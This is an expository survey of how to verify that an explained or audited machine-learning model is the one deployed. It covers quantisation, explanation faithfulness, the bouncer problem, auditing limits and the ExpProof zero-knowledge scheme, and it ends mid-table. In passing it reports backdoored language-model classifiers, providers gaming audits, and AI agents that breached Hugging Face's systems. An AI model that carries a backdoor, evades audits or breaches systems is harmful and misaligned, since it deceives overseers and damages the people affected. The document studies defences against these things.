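# Verifying deployed machine-learning models and the role of explanation in safety assurance

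## What an explanation of a deployed model refers to

A learned model is a function whose parameters are set by training on data rather than by hand. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals to flag patients whose condition may worsen, and carmakers to detect pedestrians in camera images. The rule that turns an input into an output is spread over thousands or billions of parameters, so a person learns very little from reading them. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods that produce explanations. An explanation is an account, for a stated audience, of why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general.

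Regulators and safety engineers want explanations as evidence about systems in use. However, an analyst computes the explanation from one copy of the model, often in a laboratory, while the decision that affects a patient or a driver comes from whichever copy is running at the time. If the two copies differ, the explanation may be accurate for the analyst's copy but not for the deployed one.

### From the trained model to the one that runs

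*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides a model's life into four stages. Engineers collect, clean and label data; train a model on it; verify the model, mostly by testing it on data kept out of training; and deploy it, which means joining it to ordinary software, monitoring it and updating it. These stages produce stored artefacts that determine behaviour, such as the weights (the trained parameters), the preprocessing code that scales a sensor reading before the model receives it, and the configuration file that holds an alarm threshold. Changing any one of these artefacts alone can change a decision.

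The model that runs in deployment (the inference model) is often a converted version of the model that training produced (the trained model). A common conversion is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen, so that a large model fits on a small machine. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, list what a language model's converted file depends on: the original weights, the recipe that assigns a precision to each part, the calibration data, components such as the code table used to split text into units, and the computer and compiler settings used for the conversion. They then examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular file format, 198 of which held usable files. None of the 198 had enough published information for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit.

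The file format has no field for the conversion environment, so a repository could pass that item only if its documentation supplied the details. For four well-documented repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing recipe and compiler setting themselves and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. The missing records are not evidence of tampering. Even an identical file can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware.

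### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) surveys the main ways of calculating that number. An analyst can delete or mask a feature and see how the output changes, or take the gradient of the output with respect to the input. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a feature's contribution over the possible combinations of the other features. SHAP is the best-known software for computing them.

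A counterfactual explanation gives a minimal change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives the example of a refused loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.

Explanations by internal mechanism trace how the model's learned representations combine to produce the output. *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, an undated series of posts by the company Project VAIL, reserves the word "interpretability" for this kind of explanation.

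Language models can also produce a fourth kind of explanation, which is their own stated reasons. These take the form of a short justification or a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that the model generates before its answer. The same series warns that a visible chain of thought does not explain why the model produced that particular chain.

All four fit one notation. Write E(f, x) for the explanation that a method E gives of model f at input x, and let g be the model that runs. The decision is g(x), but E(f, x) is defined without reference to g. Attribution and counterfactual methods evaluate the model at many inputs around x, so their explanations of f apply to g only if the two models agree on those inputs as well as at x. An explanation of internal mechanism requires more than matching outputs, since two networks can compute the same function through different internal steps.

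### Two models that agree and then do not

For example, an alarm on a machine might use two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Model A computes 0.8a + 0.1b, model B computes 0.1a + 0.8b, and the alarm sounds when the result exceeds 0.5. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from a reference value, which here is zero.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
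|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.9, alarm (a gives 0.8, b gives 0.1) | 0.9, alarm (a gives 0.1, b gives 0.8) |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.8, alarm | 0.1, silence |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.1, silence | 0.8, alarm |

When a = b = 1, the two models give the same output, but their attributions are reversed, and so are their counterfactuals. With b held at 1, model A stops signalling once a drops to 0.5, whereas reducing b alone never stops it. For model B, a and b swap roles. An operator who has an explanation of A while B is running will inspect the wrong sensor.

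Ordinary testing may miss the swap. Whenever a = b, both models output 0.9a, so a test set in which the two readings are always equal cannot distinguish the models, however large it is. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) formally states the general point that if two accounts agree on all the observable evidence, more evidence of the same kind will not show which is true. Yet over all combinations of a and b, weighted evenly, A and B disagree about the alarm 43 per cent of the time.

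Models trained on real data can also classify the same cases alike but have different explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which is linear, on each of 24 datasets. The study kept only the test cases that all five models classified alike, about 68 per cent on average, and compared the Shapley attributions between pairs of models. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the two rankings of features had a correlation below 0.5. On COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending, a tree model and the logistic regression rated some of the same people high-risk. The largest factor was prior convictions (38 per cent) in the tree model and age (42 per cent) in the regression.

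These models are different functions by design, though they give the same output at some inputs, as A and B do. A quantised copy will usually be far closer to its original than a decision tree is to a regression, so the 35.4 per cent does not estimate how often a deployed copy departs from the examined one. It is still evidence against treating matching outputs as proof of matching reasons. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) goes further and proves that no monitor using only predictions can detect a loss of fidelity in explanations better than chance. In its experiments, the check on explanations failed under model compression, which includes quantisation.

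### Identity, faithfulness and safety

When someone offers an explanation as evidence, people tend to conflate whether it is about the right model, whether it is faithful to that model, and whether it supports a claim of safety. These are separate questions, and their answers can differ.

**Is it about the right model?** Cryptography supplies some of the tools for checking a model's identity. A hash is a short string that a public algorithm computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a sound algorithm nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches. A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes a procedure for model files in which the publisher hashes the file and signs the hash, and the recipient hashes the received file and checks the signature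 against the new hash.

A valid signature shows that a file is intact and who signed it, but not whether an analyst examined that same file or whether the operator later loaded it. Liu and Tsai add that a signature on the original weights does not cover the quantised file, and that whoever made the quantised file can validly sign a sabotaged version. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking those signatures where the models run is still a manual step. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any signature schemes are affected, though the newer American post-quantum standards are not.

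Attestation gives evidence closer to the running system, because the hardware itself signs a statement of which software, and possibly which model, it has loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which every answer comes with a signed record linking the model's hash, its audit result, the prompt and the reply. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the audited model was driving, and that the scheme also catches the accidental deployment of a wrong version. Their audits are benchmark tests, but an explanation could take the place of these tests. Running the model inside the protected hardware cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), against $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The team expects protected graphics chips to narrow the gap considerably.

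Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Sun distinguishes it from plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation coherent, and from utility, which is whether it helps them reach their goal. A persuasive explanation can misdescribe the model completely. Researchers also disagree on how to measure faithfulness. One measure is how far the output falls when the highlighted features are removed. Another is how closely the changes that the attribution predicts match the changes that occur. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical test, which is whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. It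 finds that language models' stated reasons do help.

All of these tests compare E(f, x) with f, so even a perfect score would not assess g. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally accurate models, and another training run could have produced a different one.

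**Does it support a safety claim?** Engineers set out safety claims in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. The argument splits a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers should keep the case up to date from early development until the system goes out of service. It quotes a definition that ties the safety claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so the claim already refers to g and its surroundings.

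An explanation is one kind of evidence for such an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups evidence that explains model behaviour with test results, comparisons with a baseline, expert judgement and records from operation. An explanation can also count against the system. Suppose the claim is that the alarm sounds whenever either reading reaches 1. If A is the model that runs, a faithful explanation of A refutes this claim by showing that b carries so little weight that the alarm stays silent at a = 0, b = 1.

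Research on certification long set aside the question of whether the model examined is the one running. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that researchers mostly studied explainability and verification separately. The review excluded hardware and security as problems not specific to machine learning. That scope is reasonable for a review, but it leaves out much of what connects an examined model to a running one.

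### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the thesis about authentication is that an explanation means nothing without authentication and control. The weak form is that without them an explanation is not evidence about the system in use. Control here means that someone has specified and recorded the deployment environment (the hardware, software, settings and input sources) and that only an approved procedure can change it.

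Project VAIL comes close to the strong form in the second post of its series. It argues that beginning with explanation is "putting the cart before the horse", because analysing how a model relates to an output makes sense only once one is certain that the model produced that output. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. *You Can't Trust What You Can't Verify*, a Resilient Cyber podcast interview with its chief executive, Manish Shah, describes the company's method for recognising a model from its behaviour and ZkTorch, its system for proving that a stated model performed a computation without revealing the model's internals. Project VAIL hopes to set a universal standard for confirming that models are legitimate, comparable to the padlock in a web browser.

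Academic researchers have asked for the same link in two more modest proposals, neither of which depends on the idea that an unauthenticated explanation is meaningless. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem how a user could verify, at the moment of use, that an audit result applies to the model giving the answer. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) proposes that developers specify which records of data, preprocessing and training settings to keep, and use those records to check interpretability requirements.

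An obvious difficulty with the strong form is that an explanation of model A remains true of model A whether or not anybody deploys it. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) distinguishes explanation in production from explanation in experimentation, where researchers such as epidemiologists and physicists train a model to learn about the process behind their data. Such work may involve no deployed system, and the explanation can still be informative. A defender could reply that the claim was only about deployed systems, but that would make it the weak form.

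The weak form is harder to fault, but "no evidence" is too strong if it means that an explanation is worthless without formal authentication. A reviewer may have other grounds for thinking that f and g are the same, such as a supplier's records or matching outputs on varied tests. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the alarm runs model A, and otherwise expects B, should be 90 per cent sure that it will sound at a = 1, b = 0. The explanation of A helps that person predict what the alarm will do, but their confidence that the alarm runs A comes from other evidence. A customer who sees only the answers of a remote service has little such evidence, and a theorem limits what that customer can detect.

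## Explanations given by a remote service

A bank that scores loan applications online keeps the model on its own servers, so the applicant sees only the decision and perhaps a reason. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was their shoes. Someone turned away cannot tell whether shoes were the real reason. The paper proves that a user who receives a single decision and a single reason from a remote model likewise cannot tell whether the reason is the real one.

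### One decision and one reason

The proof concerns a classifier C that returns one of two decisions, "enter" or "bounce". Le Merrer and Trédan split each input x into legitimate features, x_l, and hidden features, x_d, which the provider does not want to mention, perhaps because the law forbids their use or because they are a business secret. C is legitimate if changing the hidden features never changes its decision. The user wants to know whether C is legitimate, but she sees only the decision and the reason given for it.

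In this setting, a reason is a statement that implies the decision. Suppose a club turns a woman away at the door and tells her, "We do not admit people in white shoes." That reason is true only if the club refuses everyone in white shoes. She can check that her shoes are white and that the reason fits the refusal, but not what happens to other people in white shoes.

She can learn very little from her two checks, because whatever rule the provider really uses, some legitimate rule would account for everything she saw. Each possible legitimate classifier either refuses or admits a person with her legitimate features. Reversing a classifier's decisions turns one kind into the other, so exactly half of them refuse her. An honest explanation of any classifier in that half would pass both checks.

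The reason may still be true, and most providers may well be honest. But if a provider is willing to deceive, its reason gives her no grounds for thinking that C is legitimate. In the notation of the previous section, she has g(x) and a sentence that the provider presents as E(g, x), but nothing guarantees that the provider derived the sentence from g.

### Incoherent pairs

A second visitor can show that the bouncer gave a false reason. In one of the paper's examples, a club admits disguised guests under 60 and refuses older ones. The bouncer tells a disguised 62-year-old that the club does not admit disguised people, but then admits a disguised 49-year-old with the same legitimate features. Because she was also disguised, a disguise cannot be enough for refusal.

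Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they have the same x_l but get different decisions. If C is legitimate, it has no such pair, because inputs with the same legitimate features must get the same decision. Conversely, if C has no such pair, its decision depends on x_l alone, so C is legitimate. A classifier therefore uses hidden features exactly when it has at least one incoherent pair, and anyone who tried every possible input would find one.

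The proof treats C as one fixed function. If the provider updates the model between the two visits, an honest service can produce what looks like an incoherent pair, so even the test for a false reason needs some assurance that the same model produced both answers. An honest service can also produce such a pair if the visitors differ in a legitimate feature that they do not know the model uses.

Most services have too many possible inputs to test them all, so a user can only test a sample. With 24 yes-or-no features, there are 16.8 million possible inputs, and each further feature doubles the number. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study that found up to 893 features in Facebook's placement of advertisements. If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance of finding at least one incoherent pair in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

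The experiment to estimate p used 30 small neural networks trained on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank clients with 24 features each. The networks classified clients as good or bad risks with an average accuracy of 77 per cent. Four features were treated as hidden: employment, sex/status, age, and whether the client was a foreigner. For each of 50 clients kept out of training, the experimenters replaced the hidden features with those of each of the other 49 and counted how often the label changed.

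| Hidden features changed | Share of pairs that were incoherent | Pairs to test for 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The last column applies the formula above. The paper gives larger counts, from 160 to 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9 per cent confidence, not the stated 99 per cent. Either way, a single loan applicant cannot submit a hundred matched applications, and a provider can limit the number of requests, though a consumer organisation might manage the search. The rates also varied widely between networks (for all four features, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points), so some networks would need a much longer search, and even then, finding nothing would not prove that C is legitimate.

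Strong discrimination is easier to catch. Suppose a service accepts 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, and the two groups have identical legitimate features. The ratio of the acceptance rates is 0.8, the threshold in an American rule of thumb for employment discrimination. If anyone the service accepts in the second group would also be accepted in the first, one matched pair in ten is incoherent, and 44 pairs are enough to detect the discrimination with 99 per cent confidence.

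### Auditing many explanations

Users could also pool the explanations they receive. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases an auditor would need to check explanations against decisions. Their auditor gets a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation, and cannot ask about others. An explanation of a classifier f at input x is a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region around x and g_x is a simple rule meant to match f inside that region. In the explanation "The bank refuses applicants under 25 who earn less than $30,000", the region is the set of applicants who meet both conditions, and the rule predicts refusal for all of them.

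The local loss at x is the share of cases in R_x on which g_x and f disagree. The auditor picks a threshold γ and estimates how many explanations have a local loss of at least γ. This estimate requires several cases from the same region, so region size matters most. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality λ as the probability that a random case falls within the smallest region the explanations use. Their main theorem shows that, for a small error tolerance ε, any auditor with fewer than roughly 1/(ελ) cases will estimate wrongly at least a third of the time for some classifier and set of explanations. They also give an auditing procedure for which the number of cases required grows as 1/λ, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

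The regions can be extremely small. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. At a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers a region with probability at most 3^(1−d). For d = 24, that bound is about one in 94 billion. The example shows how quickly the requirement can grow with the number of features, but it does not provide an estimate for a bank, because credit data do not lie on spheres.

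Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that collectives of users are "never in the position to audit explanations". This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which concerns the worst case. They accept that Anchors, a method that produces rules like the one about young applicants, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. The bound also does not apply to an auditor who can choose which inputs to submit, as the search for incoherent pairs requires.

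In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) provide separate support for the negative result. They study when a learner can estimate the average decision in the neighbourhood of each case, which is what checking an Anchors-type rule involves. Many small, separate neighbourhoods make this difficult or impossible. It can be impossible even for a learner who knows the classifier exactly, because the averages also depend on how common each kind of case is. An auditor who obtains the model may therefore still need data on the people it is used for.

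Even an honest explanation may reveal little about the model's decisions on other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, assume that an explanation is correct and call it informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions that was still possible once the user knew the decision being explained. Several standard methods fail this test for models of unlimited complexity. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function, and SHAP values and Anchors are uninformative if she knows only that it is a decision tree. The methods become informative once she knows that the model is simple, for example that the tree has limited depth. The attributions in the previous section's alarm example were revealing because both models were known to be linear. If the model could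 be arbitrary, an operator could receive a correct attribution from the right model and still learn nothing about the next reading.

### When the parties' interests conflict

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer debugging a model, the person choosing the explanation wants the most revealing one available. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank refusing a loan, the bank has an incentive to choose an explanation that gives the applicant few grounds to contest the refusal. Legal debates about a right to an explanation mostly concern adversarial settings.

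Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only approximations that depend on the method, its settings and the comparison data. On the German Credit data, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so a bank could truthfully report whichever it liked. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

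Authenticating an explanation is not enough to make it trustworthy. Proof that it came from the right model would rule out an invented reason, but the provider could still select a convenient one unless it had fixed the explanation method in advance.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that explanations are useless to an examiner who can query the model, because she can test its decisions directly. For example, she can find an incoherent pair from decisions alone. But "useless" is too strong. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies language-model classifiers that return a short justification with each label. When an attacker had tampered with the training data, the label often changed without a justification grounded in the input to support it. This mismatch was a strong warning sign, even from a single query, but it weakened when the attack also disguised the justification. The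 paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates" and leaves open how to establish that a stated reason caused the decision.

An examiner who uses explanations should not let them determine what she checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that verifying only the factors an explanation reports creates an incentive to leave factors out. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the explanation removes that incentive without increasing the total amount of checking.

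### What an inspector can change

The bouncer result assumes that the user has no access to the model, that the provider has made no commitment binding it to one model, and that each user sees only her own case. A regulator who can demand records of many decisions sees more than one case, and one who can examine the model itself has the access that users lack, but neither power binds the provider to one model.

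Le Merrer and Trédan told Kayser-Bril (2019), in *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*, that checks should take place at least partly on the provider's premises, just as food inspectors go into the kitchen instead of judging a restaurant by its dishes. They also recalled the Dieselgate scandal, in which Volkswagen and other carmakers programmed cars to behave differently in pollution tests than on the road.

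A regulator who only sends queries faces the same risk, because a provider that recognises the regulator's queries can answer them differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches returned. They calculate that in a fairness audit with 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, two false answers can hide an excess disparity of one percentage point. They propose making the provider answer a much larger set of queries without learning which ones the auditor will use. To hide the disparity, the provider must then falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

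Access to the model's internals helps with some questions more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to recognise when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only yes-or-no outputs, the detectors did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had. Given the model's raw score and all its hidden layers, they averaged about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But more queries helped more than deeper access when measuring the gap in average predictions between two groups. The models tested were small classifiers with five input features, so the scores themselves may not carry over to commercial systems.

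In practice, inspectors can have far less than full access. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days on seven questions agreed in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved in the breach.

An inspector with access to every file on a provider's servers still needs evidence that the model she is examining made the disputed decision, and that the provider will keep using that model after the inspection. A cryptographic commitment to the model can supply part of this evidence without revealing the model to every customer. *ExpProof* (2025) uses such a commitment to prove that an explanation came from the committed model.

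## A cryptographic proof that an explanation came from the committed model

In 2025, Yadav, Laufer, Boneh and Chaudhuri designed *ExpProof* for companies that must explain their decisions but want to keep their models secret. With it, a bank can convince a loan applicant that the decision and the explanation came from the same committed model, and that the bank followed a stated explanation method. The applicant needs only her own case to check this. The bank can no longer invent a reason, though it may have chosen a method that tends to produce the reason it wants to give.

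The stated method is LIME. What the applicant learns from a valid proof therefore depends on what LIME can reveal.

### What LIME calculates

LIME is a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a model f at an input x, LIME draws points z_1, ..., z_n near x and runs the model on each. Every point gets a weight π_i = exp(−‖x − z_i‖²/σ²), which shrinks with its distance from x at a rate set by σ. LIME then looks for the list of coefficients w, one per feature, that minimises

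Σ π_i (f(z_i) − w·z_i)² + α‖w‖₁

The sum measures how badly a linear formula with coefficients w reproduces the model's outputs, and errors at points close to x count most. The last term, α times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, pushes small coefficients to zero. Statisticians call this kind of fit a lasso. The explanation consists of the K features with the largest coefficients.

If f is model A from the alarm example, which computes 0.8a + 0.1b, the fit without the last term returns 0.8 and 0.1 wherever the samples fall. Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a non-linear classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

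For a non-linear model, the coefficients also depend on which points LIME samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. If a bank could choose the samples and settings after seeing the applicant's data, it could run LIME many times and send her the most innocent-looking result.

### The exchange between bank and applicant

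ExpProof removes that freedom with commitments and a zero-knowledge proof. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it holds secret data satisfying a public condition, without revealing the data. Here the secret data are mainly the model's weights, and the condition is that those weights produce the given decision and explanation. The exchange has four steps.

1. Before any applicant asks, the bank publishes a commitment to the weights and another to a secret random number r_p. The model's architecture and the LIME settings are public.
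2. The applicant sends her input x and a random number r_v of her own.
3. The bank computes the decision and uses r_p + r_v as the key of a hash function that generates the samples. It runs the model on them, fits the coefficients, and returns the decision, the explanation and the proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

The bank had to fix r_p before it saw r_v, and the applicant never learns r_p, so neither of them can steer the samples.

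The proof shows that the samples came from the agreed key, that the committed model weights gave the stated output at x and at every sample, and that the reported features have the largest coefficients. The proof software cannot handle exponentials directly, so the bank proves that each weight π_i matches an entry in a precomputed table.

Yadav and colleagues derive four main guarantees from this design. The bank uses the same model for all inputs, uses that model for both prediction and explanation, and runs the explanation algorithm correctly. The weights also stay secret, except for what the decisions and explanations reveal. In the notation of the first section, the applicant now has g(x) and E(g, x), with good evidence that both were computed with the same g.

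A commitment does not show that anyone has examined the model behind it. An inspector who has studied the bank's weights could ask the bank to open the commitment to her, then check that the committed weights match the ones she studied. Every later proof against that commitment would then refer to the model she studied. If the bank retrains the model, it has to publish a new commitment, and she has to repeat the inspection.

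### Checking an optimum without finding it

A zero-knowledge proof of this kind works on a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Software that fits a lasso usually improves an initial guess over many rounds, and each round would make the circuit larger. The bank can avoid this by fitting the coefficients with ordinary software and proving only that no other coefficients would do much better.

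Let y_i be the model's output at z_i, and suppose for simplicity that all samples have weight 1. Scaled as in ExpProof's circuit, the quantity to minimise is

P(w) = (1/2n) Σ (y_i − w·z_i)² + α‖w‖₁

Now take any n numbers v_1, ..., v_n such that, for each feature, the sum of v_i times that feature's value at z_i lies between −α and α. Define

D(v) = Σ v_i y_i − (n/2) Σ v_i²

D(v) is at most P(w) for every w. Let r_i be the error y_i − w·z_i. Because (r_i − n v_i)² is never negative, (1/2n) Σ r_i² is at least Σ v_i r_i − (n/2) Σ v_i². The condition on v also implies that α‖w‖₁ is at least Σ v_i (w·z_i). Adding the two inequalities gives P(w) ≥ D(v).

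D(v) is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable value, and the difference P(w) − D(v) is the duality gap. If the gap is at most ε, then P(w) is within ε of the optimum. The circuit only has to evaluate both formulas once and check the condition on v. The bank can compute a suitable v from its w with a short formula. The check has to allow some gap because whole-number arithmetic rounds the coefficients.

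For example, suppose there is one feature, with samples at 1 and −1 where the model outputs 1 and −1, and let α be 0.1. Then P(w) = ½(1 − w)² + 0.1|w|, which has its minimum of 0.095 at w = 0.9. If a bank submits w = 0.88 with v = (0.05, −0.05), then P = 0.0952 and D = 0.095, a gap of 0.0002. To claim that the feature has no influence, the bank must submit w = 0, where P = 0.5. No permitted v makes D greater than 0.095, so the gap is at least 0.405 and the proof fails.

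The value of ε matters because the gap limits P(w) and only indirectly limits the coefficients. In this example, an ε of 0.005 would let the bank report any coefficient from 0.8 to 1.0. ExpProof makes ε public, so a regulator can at least object if it is too large.

### Tests on credit and income data

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, Adult (14 features), Credit (23 features) and a 20-feature version of German Credit. They trained neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six decision trees. The proof software required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered test accuracy by about 1 per cent. The proofs ran on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, without explicit parallelisation. Each explanation used 300 samples and reported five features, and the results are averages over 50 test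 cases.

The team compared four variants of LIME, which sampled from either a uniform or a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and weighted the samples either by distance or equally. They measured fidelity by drawing 1,000 new points near x and counting how often the linear approximation and the model gave the same decision. The variants had similar fidelity, with overlapping error bars, although Gaussian sampling did slightly better on Credit. Distance weights made the proofs require more computation without clearly improving the explanations, so the team favours Gaussian sampling without them.

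For neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 KB in size. That is fast enough for a loan application, but slower than LIME alone. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples.

Standard LIME's coefficients aren't useful when x is far from any input that the model would decide differently, because all the samples get the same decision. The fidelity score can still be high, since an approximation that always predicts refusal agrees perfectly with the model wherever the model always refuses. ExpProof therefore includes a variant called BorderLIME, which moves away from x in small steps in several random directions until the decision changes. It then explains the nearest point where the decision changed, so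 the applicant learns what matters in a borderline case near hers.

| Model and method | Generating the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

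All four rows use Gaussian sampling without distance weights. BorderLIME's explanations were as faithful as standard LIME's, and sometimes more faithful. Raising the sample count from 300 to 5,000 improved fidelity for all the neural-network variants. However, the published proof times are for 300 samples, and each additional sample adds another model run that must be proved.

### What a valid proof leaves open

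Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can train a model to look harmless under LIME. During training, the bank penalizes explanations that reveal the features it wants to hide, which results in a model that makes biased decisions but produces innocuous explanations. The bank can commit to this model and run LIME on it honestly, and every proof will pass. The explanation came from the committed model, but it misleads the applicant about how that model treats people.

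They suggest proofs of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used type of tree model: the owner must show that it knows a dataset from which the stated training algorithm produces the committed model. This would rule out an undisclosed penalty, but it would not show that the data were fair. Proving the training of large models is also much harder than proving one use of them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proof times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but it times only the operations of a forward pass, the calculation from input to output. Training repeats that calculation an enormous number of times. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) finds that many cryptographic schemes for certifying models rest on assumptions that can fail in practice.

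Another weakness is that the bank chooses the settings. Making them public prevents it from tailoring the method to each applicant, but before it commits, it can still choose a σ or a sampling rule that suits it. Even with sensible settings, LIME may describe the model poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

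The proof also starts from the numbers that enter the model and does not check how they were computed. In ExpProof's experiments, preprocessing code standardised each continuous feature by subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread. Suppose the bank's code uses an average income of $50,000 and a spread of $20,000. An applicant's income of $40,000 then enters the model as −0.5. If someone changes the average in the configuration file to $60,000, her income enters as −1, and the bank can give her a valid proof about −1. She could notice the change only if she knew the correct conversion.

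The proof also does not cover what happens after the model produces its output. The bank may not have acted on that output, or an employee or a second rule may have overturned it.

### Proofs for larger models

ExpProof's neural networks had fewer than 700 parameters each. The library it uses, ezkl, cannot handle language models of ordinary size. In tests reported in *NanoZK* (2026), ezkl ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine when models used more than 512 values per token. Even the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses 768.

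Specialised systems can handle much larger models, but they prove only the model's outputs, not an explanation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single inference of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved complete replies from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute and from Gemma 3 at about 86. Short texts take longer per token. With the same prover on 32 processor threads, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens from the smallest GPT-2 tested and 526 seconds from the largest.

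Two systems from November 2026 handle far bigger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves longer texts but does not hide the weights. The table takes its Sable figures from Solberg and its FlashProve figures from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

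| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
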